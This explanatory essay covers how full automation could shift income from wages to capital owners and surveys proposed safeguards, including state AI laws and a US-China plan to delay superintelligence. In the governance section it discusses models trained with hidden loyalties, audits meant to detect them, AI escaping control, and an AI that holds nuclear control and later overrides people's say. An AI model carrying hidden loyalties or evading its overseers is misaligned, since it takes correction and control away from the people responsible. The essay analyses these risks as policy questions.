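Machines that obeyed the law and meant no harm could still leave most people without paid work. Optimists expect those people to live on investments, gifts or government payments. Economists disagree about how many people would own enough to live on and whether wages would disappear.

Much of the recent debate responds to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. They argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments redistribute wealth on a very large scale.

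### Why wealth has not snowballed so far

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital is everything productive apart from labour, such as tools, offices and factories, and until now it has needed people to use it. A carpenter with two hammers gains very little from a third, so each extra hammer earns its owner less. Better equipment also makes the carpenter more valuable. When the rich accumulate capital, they therefore lower their own returns and raise wages. In developed countries, capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, although the stock of machinery has grown enormously.

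There is good evidence for this view. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, at least in the United States, firms can't easily replace labour with capital. Growth in the richest countries has also been fairly steady for centuries, when it should have accelerated if machines could multiply without workers.

AI could remove the need for workers. If robots can build, run and repair other robots, adding a robot doesn't require adding a worker, and each robot keeps earning money however many others there are. Trammell and Patel expect the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, to rise to 1 in such an economy. They call an economy fully automated when every product has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a close substitute. They add that people might still work, perhaps even for high pay.

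### A worked example

The usual way to study this is the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*ᵖ + (1 − *a*) × *L*ᵖ]^(1/*p*), where *p* = 1 − 1/*σ*

*Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour, and each starts at 1. The weight *a* is the initial capital share. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, *σ* is 2. Extra capital raises the capital share when *σ* is above 1 and lowers it when *σ* is below 1, because capital and labour are then poor substitutes for each other.

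Suppose that *a* is 1/3 and that capital per worker grows 10,000-fold. If *σ* is 2, then *p* is 1/2, and the square root of 10,000 is 100. The sum in the brackets is 100/3 + 2/3, or 34, and output is 34², or 1,156 times what it was. Capital contributes 33.3 of the 34, so its share of income rises from 33% to 98%. Workers get only 2%, but the economy is so much bigger that the average wage rises 34-fold.

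| Elasticity (*σ*) | Capital share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 1.5 times as high | 2.25 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 21.5 times as high | 21.5 times as high |
| 2 | 98% | 1,156 times as high | 34 times as high |
| Infinite | 99.98% | 3,334 times as high | unchanged |

The labour share is therefore an unreliable guide to whether workers are getting poorer. With an elasticity of 0.5, workers receive almost all the income but are only 2.25 times as well off, because most of the machines stand idle for lack of people to use them. With an elasticity of 2, they grow rich even though their share collapses. Workers gain nothing only if machines are perfect replacements for people, and even then their wages don't fall.

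### How wages could fall

An employer won't pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. If a robot does an hour's work for $20, the wage for that work can't stay far above $20, and if the robot's price later drops to $1, the wage has to drop to about $1 too. Workers could still afford as much as before if everything they bought also became 20 times cheaper, but land and energy would stay scarce, so their prices wouldn't fall that far.

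If natural resources are limited, wages could fall even as machines greatly increase output. This can be illustrated with an example in which machines and people are interchangeable, the supply of natural resources is fixed, and resource owners always receive 5% of income, which is roughly their share of world income today according to Trammell and Patel. If machines make the total workforce 10,000 times as large, output rises about 6,300-fold but wages fall by 37%, because the larger workforce shares the same land and energy. If resource owners received 20% of income instead, wages would fall by 84%.

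Many economists reply that people would always keep a comparative advantage. Even if machines were better at everything, employers would profit most by using them where their advantage was greatest and leaving the rest to people. This shows that people could earn something, but not that they could earn enough to eat. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the programmer Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if a model did all his work better, faster and for less than the cost of his food.

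Companies might also turn down people who offered to work for nothing, because employing them could reduce output or quality. In Patel's June 2026 interview, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he suggests that companies will organise production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in their own way. Trammell agrees that one human step could slow production or lower the quality of the whole product.

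An analysis by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, implies that companies could prosper without ordinary customers, which weakens the common reassurance that they can't let everyone become poor. He found that the economy would shrink from the loss of displaced workers' spending only if the owners of capital wanted nothing more and also stopped investing. He considers that very unlikely, since people who owned superhuman AI would have plenty of reasons to build more data centres.

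### Who would own the machines

If wages fell to almost nothing, people's incomes would depend on what they owned. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give the US figure as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares they estimate well over 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. About a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned.

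If all forms of wealth did equally well, an economy without wages would have an income Gini of about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually part of the home they live in. An ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or running data centres, and very rich people won't compete to buy it. Most of its price pays for the building and for being near other people, not for the land. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. So land suited to robot factories could become very valuable without making most homeowners rich.

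Gaps in wealth could also widen every year. Suppose two families start with the same wealth, and one reinvests 90% of its returns while the other reinvests half. If capital earns 10% a year, the first family is about 6 times as rich as the second after 50 years. If capital earns 30%, as it might in a very fast-growing economy, the first family is about 143 times as rich. Today, heirs often squander fortunes, and new entrepreneurs overtake established rich families. Trammell and Patel expect both to happen less when AI manages investments and starts new companies, and trusts limit heirs' spending. Young people who now save from their wages would instead depend on what their parents gave them.

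Rich investors also have access to better investments. The proportion of US corporate capital in private companies, which ordinary savers can't easily buy into, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. This part of the argument weakened a little when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. By June, Trammell himself expected the leading AI companies to go public soon, and thought it would gradually become easier for most people to invest in the whole economy.

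Much of this concerns inequality rather than poverty. In the example, the family that reinvests only half its returns at 30% still ends up more than 1,000 times richer than it started. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept 1,000 times his present wealth and a life without ageing even if other people owned galaxies, although he worries that such wealth would turn into power. A quarter of Americans have nothing to invest, which is more troubling for the second condition of safety, that people live at least as well as now.

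The argument also holds only if the owners are still people. Mowshowitz points out that AI systems would make the best investment decisions, so if the law let them own property, they might end up with nearly all of it. Kulveit also expects the human share of capital to fall towards zero.

### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Their great advantage was labour that they weren't using well. They could import machines and methods developed elsewhere, which quickly made their workers more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, that advantage would be gone. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it had at the start. A country that started with a twentieth as much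 capital per person as America would go on earning about a twentieth as much per person.

Such a country might still get richer, because its capital would grow too, but it would have lost its best route to catching up. Natural resources would make up for that loss in only a few countries. Companies are building data centres in the Gulf for its oil, not its workers, but resources account for such a small share of world income that the poorest countries would still be poor if they owned all of them. Foreigners also own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

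Imas is also worried about poor countries, although he is more hopeful than Trammell about work in rich ones. Many poor countries get their income from making standard goods for export. If rich countries can make those goods at home with machines, the exporters lose both the jobs and the income that might have paid for new kinds of work. He also describes a better outcome, in which AI models that anyone can download stay only a few months behind the best. Poor countries could then skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking became more common there than in Germany.

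Trammell advises countries to buy shares in the world economy now, either through a national fund or by helping citizens invest. This is sensible, because even small savings would grow quickly if returns were very high. But the countries that most need to do this have the least to invest, and few of them own much of the companies that make AI or its chips.

### Work that people want from people

The main alternative to this bleak view of wages comes from Imas's *What will be scarce?* (April 2026). He expects a growing part of the economy to be what he calls the relational sector, in which customers value a product partly because a person provided it, as with teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and live performance. Starbucks, which could have automated its cafés years ago, tried using fewer staff and more machines, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

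Like Kurzweil, Imas bases his forecast on what happened when American workers left farming. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on other things. He cites research attributing more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to people getting richer and wanting different things, and the rest to changes in prices. Rich households already spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services. If AI makes manufactured goods almost free, Imas expects people to spend much of what they save on work done by other people.

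He and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which they asked people to bid for art prints, varying how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made by AI. People seemed to feel that a machine could always produce another.

The experiment supports Imas's claim that human involvement can be worth paying for, but it measures the value of rarity, which most jobs can't offer. Someone might pay extra to own the only copy of a picture and not care whether a person or a machine fills in their insurance forms. A patient may prefer a human nurse today but change their mind if machines provide much better care. Imas replies that a job can continue to exist even if a person does only one of its tasks, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis after AI has done everything else. That would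 keep doctors employed, but perhaps fewer of them.

Trammell replies that people may spend their extra money on new products rather than on human services. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who knows that machines are coming and might expect people to get all the yogurt, yurts and horse-like transport they want, then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and they still spend almost nothing on human performers despite being hundreds of times richer. AI would also speed up the invention of new products. This is a strong point against predicting future spending from what rich people buy now, since they can only choose among things that already exist. But performers are a small part of what Imas has in mind. The sectors he lists, including care, education and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million Americans.

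Trammell admits that the opposite could happen. If people soon had all they wanted of what machines made, prices would fall faster than quantities rose, and the machine sector would shrink as a share of spending even while it produced far more. Something like this has happened with computing. The number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillion-fold, yet the share of income spent on computing has fallen. AI may be reversing that decline. Patel said in June 2026 that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had since come out.

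Even if most people had enough, a few owners who always wanted more computers, factories or planets would save more than everyone else and eventually own most of the wealth. Their spending would then determine what the economy produced, and little of it would go to nurses or teachers. Imas answers that great industrialists have usually died and left behind libraries, but he accepts that a few exceptions could still bring this about, especially if people stop dying.

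The relational sector could pay well even if it were small. If owners of capital spent only 5% of their income on services from people, and those people spent half of their own income on each other's services, wages would make up about 9% of all income. If total income, measured in machine-made goods, had also grown 1,000-fold, the average worker could still buy more than 100 times as many of those goods as today. But she couldn't buy more of other people's time, and her job would depend on the tastes of the machines' owners.

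### Whether capital could take everything

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but thinks that a labour share of zero is an extreme case. For labour's share to fall that far, either machines must be able to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow without limit. Capital will keep growing only if each new machine, however many already exist, earns enough to cover its own loss of value and to persuade someone to invest the money instead of spending it.

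Rapid progress makes this harder because machines go out of date faster. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year. If investors also want a 3% return for waiting, a machine has to earn 33% a year. If returns ever drop below that, even at some vast level of wealth, people stop adding capital and capital's share of income settles at perhaps 60% or 80%.

His objection is strong in the worked example. If capital is worth three years of output at the start, it earns about 11% a year before depreciation. If owners need 8% and the elasticity is 2, they would stop adding capital when it had roughly tripled, and the capital share would be about 46%. Saving alone would never produce the 10,000-fold increase. That would require far better or cheaper machines, which AI companies are trying to build.

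Mowshowitz thinks Albrecht has missed the point. He sees no use in asking how easily machines and people can replace each other if machines do everything better. He is right about that endpoint, but Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades before it, when people would still do some of the work. For someone living through those decades, it matters a great deal whether labour's share of income stops at 30% or keeps falling, and whether total income grows fast enough to make up for the smaller share.

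### What the figures for 2026 show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, reports that US workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. By a broader Commerce Department measure, 2026 could become the only year since 1929 when workers received less than half of national income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

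Most of the decline in US workers' share of national income came before modern AI. The share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The economist Gregory Daco argued in September that recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Some economists doubt that the long decline is real. Imas cites research suggesting that it disappears if statisticians use the same accounting rules throughout.

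The drop within 2026 is harder to dismiss, since the share fell by a percentage point between the first quarter and the third. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay by only 0.7% after inflation. An early shift towards capital would look like this, with pay still rising but more slowly than output. It could also be an ordinary boom in profits, and the quarterly figures are unreliable. The Bureau first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9%.

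Employment figures give a stronger hint of AI's effect on jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think this is mostly because companies have not hired people, rather than because they have dismissed them, and name AI as a possible cause. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes data showing that some recent graduates, particularly in computer science, face a job market as bad as in a major recession.

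In June, Imas said that any effect of AI on jobs was barely visible, and he dismissed computer science graduates' complaints as anecdotes. That now looks too confident. But AI is only one possible explanation for the missing jobs. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in the year before white-collar employment began to fall. Imas's theory would also predict growth in other jobs, at least if the new jobs pay well.

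History gives some reason to doubt that people would still have an income when machines do the work. American telephone companies gradually automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940. Most of the operators who lost their jobs found other work, but for less money. A slow decline like this might hurt people more than a sudden one, because governments tend to act quickly when unemployment jumps but may do little when wages slowly fall.

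### What would settle the question

Economists could learn most by measuring how much more customers will pay to have a human do the work. Imas suggests offering people the same service with and without a person doing each part of it, and comparing what they will pay. If the premium for a human teacher or nurse stays high as AI improves and incomes rise, Imas is probably right. If it shrinks, or if people keep finding new machine-made things to buy instead, Trammell's forecast looks better. Nobody has collected this information on a large scale, and Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project for data".

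Pay in relational jobs, such as care, teaching and hospitality, would be another good test. People who lose office work will look for these jobs, and wages will fall if demand for the services doesn't keep up. Rising employment would then be misleading, because more people would be sharing about the same amount of money. Official statistics may be slow to show any of this. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that jobs that emerge from new technologies can be hard to capture in such data.

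To find out how far machines can replace people, researchers should look at whole supply chains. Even in computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the income once the work that went into the machines and materials is included. Trammell argues that no product's supply chain has yet been completely automated. If capital's share approached 100% across a product's whole supply chain, including mining, that would show that machines could multiply without human labor. If this happened in many industries, and firms could also replace workers easily enough to put the elasticity of substitution above 1, the reason wealth didn't snowball in the past would no longer apply.

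Regular surveys of who owns shares would show how many people were prepared for a collapse in wages. The collapse might do little harm if ownership spread quickly, but if two-fifths of Americans still had no shares when it came, they would have to find work that people still wanted humans to do, or rely on someone else to support them.

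## Safeguards on who controls AI

People who rely on someone else for income are safer if they can restrain whoever provides it. Proposals for such restraints range from rules that a single company could adopt to a treaty that would delay superintelligence by ten years.

### Rules inside companies and governments

Davidson and colleagues, who warned that AI could make coups easier, want developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, so that a leader couldn't command a perfectly obedient workforce. Developers would put these rules in their contracts with governments and in the public documents that describe how a model should behave. A robot soldier could then refuse an unlawful order, as a human soldier can. These safeguards would work even against a selfish ruler if the training succeeded and he couldn't have the system retrained.

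Law-following AI is a good defence against a military coup, but a weaker one against an elected leader who changes the law first, because an AI that obeyed every valid law would go on obeying that leader. Letting the AI decide for itself which laws deserve obedience would give it a power that nobody had voted for it to have. Either kind of AI would have to take sides if the president and the highest court disagreed about what the law was.

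Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models, their training data and their training code for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent groups to test whether models follow their published rules, and security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with a model. These measures would make it harder for a dishonest chief executive to plant a loyalty, and an honest one would lose little by agreeing to them. The main weakness is that auditors might still miss a hidden loyalty.

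Exclusive access can be remedied more simply, by giving several independent bodies the same capabilities. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Rivals would then check each other even if all were selfish. But each additional body with access to a dangerous system creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse it.

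Governments also need rules for their own use of AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests testing how AI behaves in government work and getting legislatures and courts to use more AI so they can keep up with an automated executive branch. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that people should assume they will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and should build a system that would survive him.

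Many of these rules would fail Fisher's test, because a tyrant could repeal them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many of them on the way to seizing power. They reply that no single person could remove some of the others, such as limits that a supplier builds into its software, and that a leader may never consider a coup unless he sees a clear opportunity. They also argue that powerful people have a reason to support the rules now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. One reader of their work suggested, more cynically, that leaders would use the danger of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another reader answered that only one small group can win that way, so almost everyone would do better with rules that bind them all.

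In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the supply chain and banned it from US government contracts, along with any business that used its products, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. The company's published limits were a real restraint, since it held to them against a very powerful customer. But the customer could look for a supplier with fewer scruples, so such limits protect the public only if every capable supplier adopts them or a law imposes them. Officials could also fairly object that an unelected company was setting these limits.

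### What the state laws require

American states have begun to make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on each new model, and send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

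New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to receive the reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also name anyone who owns at least 5% of the company. This could help the public see who profits from AI, but it does not reliably show who controls AI, since founders with a small stake can hold most of the votes, as Anthropic's do.

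Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits address a gap in the other two laws, under which companies largely assess themselves.

Courts can enforce these laws against companies whatever their motives, but the penalties are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California Assembly committee recorded that lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. Every company with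 the full set of duties earns over $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of its revenue, and bad publicity might cost it more.

The California and New York laws mainly address accidents and misuse. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The AI must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A coup in which AI carried out a person's orders would mostly fall outside this definition, because someone would be overseeing the AI. A bloodless coup would fall outside it altogether unless it caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, which could include many steps an elected leader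 might take towards unchecked power.

Regular summaries of internal risks could still help indirectly by alerting state officials that a company was keeping a very powerful system to itself. But California's law might not help an employee who discovered a hidden loyalty unless the loyalty also created a catastrophic risk or the company had broken the law in some other way.

State laws may not survive federal opposition either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge any that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

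### Federal access before release

The federal government has gained more control over new models than any state. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

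This protects against misuse better than the state laws do, because officials can examine a dangerous model before the public gets it and may be able to block its release. A selfish company would have to take that threat seriously, since losing weeks of sales costs far more than a $1 million fine.

The arrangement does little to prevent the concentration of power and might make it worse. It gives the executive branch early access to the strongest systems and a way to punish companies that displease it. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Published criteria and quick court review would make it harder for a president to use these powers against his opponents.

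### A deal between the United States and China

None of these rules would slow an intelligence explosion much. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a far more ambitious proposal. *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a story about what governments should do, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen of the project told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

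Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It would work roughly as follows:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The project thinks they could find about 98.5%, because only a few factories make the chips and most are in data centres too large to hide.
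2. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing.
3. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres.
5. If they solve it, perhaps around 2040, aligned AI takes control of the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and humans continue to decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes after that.

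The extra time mainly addresses the danger of machines that nobody can control. To keep power from becoming concentrated, the plan would make companies publish nearly all their AI research. The models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and some of the data would stay secret. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the project's supplements, argues that this would almost eliminate hidden loyalties, because American and Chinese monitors would record every step of training and the public could inspect the record. Rival companies could also use the published methods to catch up.

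This is one of the few proposals that could work even if everyone involved were selfish. Each government would have a reason to expose the other's cheating, and each company would have a reason to expose its rivals'. But the two governments could still agree to hide something from everyone else. Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they would have to publish the results.

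Openness would help secret projects too. By the supplement's guess, about 67% of new methods would leak to them, compared with 14% under the strictest secrecy. The project accepts this because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. Its fallback is to let independent auditors see what the public can't, though the public would then have to trust them. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* also treats audits as the realistic alternative.

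If the agreement on a ten-year delay collapsed after several years, the United States and China would have many more chips than when they signed it and could race faster than before. The plan would therefore let each country destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since the deal. They might do this with a remote switch, or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

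Alexander gives several reasons not to delay for much longer than a decade or two. Arms-control agreements often fail. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Someone could also eventually use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI, and better technology might one day let a university-sized laboratory build one.

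### Whether the deal would happen and last

Kokotajlo and his coauthors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt their plan or something like it. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He prefers those odds to the present course, on which he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI.

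A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement would collapse or weaken greatly by then. If this estimate and Kokotajlo's are both right, at most three in ten failures of the agreement would end in catastrophe. The plan therefore depends heavily on its measures for undoing progress after a collapse, and nobody has tried anything like them.

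Persuading the United States and China to sign may be harder than checking that they comply. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that China would want American research and time to catch up, the concessions the United States would be least willing to make. If the deal preserved America's lead instead, China would see it as an attempt to hold it back.

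*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical essay on LessWrong, doubts that China would feel desperate enough to accept the deal. It puts Chinese AI about eight months behind American AI, but notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. Its main criticism is that the plan describes in great detail how the two countries could destroy each other's computers, but barely covers how they would settle a disagreement first. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but the equivalent signal for a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree with one another. One country might also destroy the other's computers for an unrelated reason, such as to cripple an economy that depends on them more than its own does.

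Kokotajlo replied that his team would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loosely organised agreement would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why either government would accept such a large and definite risk to its economy.

He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which build on American advances. One early step would be to make each company use 80% of its computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. This would make a sudden intelligence explosion inside a single company less likely. Officials could enforce the rule without waiting for a treaty, but it would fail if they preferred to win the race.

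Plan A gives people less protection against a head of government. When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo whether full transparency would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, he answered, "I don't think it's enough." He hopes voters would also have honest AI advisers to warn them, and governments would restrict AI designed to manipulate people.

The plan's last stage offers stronger protection, because an aligned AI that controlled the nuclear weapons could refuse to help with a coup. But this stage would replace governance safeguards with one that depends on the AI's motives. People would keep their say over ordinary policy because the AI wanted them to, and they might have no remedy if it changed its mind or its makers had given it the wrong values.

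### Bans and shared principles

Others want to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this and includes an example agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is similar, though its writers stress that they are not policymakers or experts in international law.

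A successful ban would protect people from an uncontrollable superintelligence and from anyone who hoped to rule with one. It would also be simpler to enforce than Plan A, because inspectors would have to find and stop large computing projects but wouldn't need to read the code or decide which methods were safe. Selfish governments might comply if they feared superintelligence and could see that their rivals were complying too. However, a ban wouldn't prevent anyone from using existing AI for surveillance or propaganda, and people would lose benefits such as faster medical research.

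The main weakness of a shutdown is that it might have to last a very long time. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to a shutdown but worries that a new president could abandon it before researchers had solved alignment. Plan A would at least use the delay to have AI work on alignment. Supporters of a shutdown could reply that Plan A requires building millions of expert-level machines before anyone knows how to trust them.

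Britain has proposed a much milder safeguard. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will promote when it leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

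The compact mainly addresses machines escaping control and, through disclosure and checks, careless companies. Its central principle doesn't specify which humans should be in control, so a dictator with perfectly obedient AI could satisfy it. Shared principles also wouldn't restrain selfish governments unless countries turned them into enforceable laws. Burnham has indicated that Britain's AI bill should come after the international principles, according to Business Quarter (2026), although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September.

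### Whether controls would concentrate power in the state

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier thinks Plan A would give governments the tools for repression. In criticism quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he argues that states have usually been responsible for the worst horrors of the past, and businesses much less often. He thinks equipment that lets officials watch data centres and shut down training would be very useful to an authoritarian. He also notes that inspectors would look for countries breaking the agreement, not for governments abusing it. He would rather rely on many competing institutions and on trial and error, with special precautions only for a narrow set of dangers such as biological weapons.

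Privacy is the clearest example of what people could lose. According to the LessWrong essay, nearly all AI under Plan A would run in places that governments could physically monitor. Some services could promise to keep no record of what customers did, but they would be limited worldwide to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while other services could use up to 100 billion. At those limits, about one millionth of the world's AI computing power would be fully private. People would by then be using AI to run businesses and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read everything would know a great deal about its opponents.

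Plan A replies that governments already have much of this power. An American president can use emergency production laws to take over a company's work, or block its models with export controls. Plan A argues that the new monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington could see anyway. This is a good answer about research but a weaker one about private conversations. A government that needs a company to hand over its records must usually give a reason, and the company can object in court. Direct access to the hardware would remove that obstacle.

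In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander rejects the charge that tracking chips would create a "global panopticon". His objection is reasonable, because inspectors would visit a few factories and some enormous data centres, not people's homes. But knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what anyone uses it for, and the critics are more worried about monitoring how chips are used.

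Many critics also object to Plan A's ban on new advanced open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can run such a model on its own machines, where officials can't easily monitor it and the developer can't secretly change it. Even people who never use one may benefit, just as widespread encryption makes it harder for a government to treat people as suspects for using it. Kokotajlo says Plan A would still work fairly well without the ban and with far more private use. He concedes that terrorists would probably use open models to engineer pandemics eventually, but thinks better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

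Open models would spread power less than their supporters hope. If everyone had the same model, whoever owned the most chips could still run the most copies of it. Krier makes a similar point against Plan A's promise to help smaller companies catch up, citing research that computing power has become more important relative to better methods. Publishing research would not give those companies the chips they need to use it.

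Competition is a better check on a company with a hidden agenda than on an uncontrollable machine. Customers can leave a company they distrust, and rivals have a reason to publicise its misconduct. But rivals also have a reason to take risks with safety, and a fast intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, as Cotra warned. Krier doubts such a sudden leap will happen. If he is right, the case for keeping governments out is much stronger.

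One commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that almost any plan for sharing power has a similar version in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would prefer that version. The commenter therefore thinks only a complete shutdown could avoid concentrating power. Kokotajlo replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be far less dangerous than a single dictator.

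The commenter's argument also applies to a shutdown, because the governments enforcing it could ban everyone else's projects and secretly continue their own. The same argument would seem to rule out constitutions, since rulers would usually prefer to govern without limits. Yet some constitutions have lasted for centuries, because enough soldiers, officials and voters would resist a ruler who broke them. An agreement on AI would need similar support, even after machines had taken over the soldiers' and officials' work.

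## Safeguards that share the gains and protect the unenhanced

Limiting who controls AI would not by itself give anyone an income. Proposals for sharing the gains range from ordinary taxes to giving every living person a couple of galaxies. Proposals for protecting unenhanced people mostly extend existing laws. Many of these measures could work while people can still vote, strike or refuse to pay, but they would be much harder to keep in force once the people they benefit had no bargaining power.

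### Standards for dividing the gains

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) ask which features of superintelligence should change people's views on sharing, whatever those views were before. They don't try to settle how equal a society should be.

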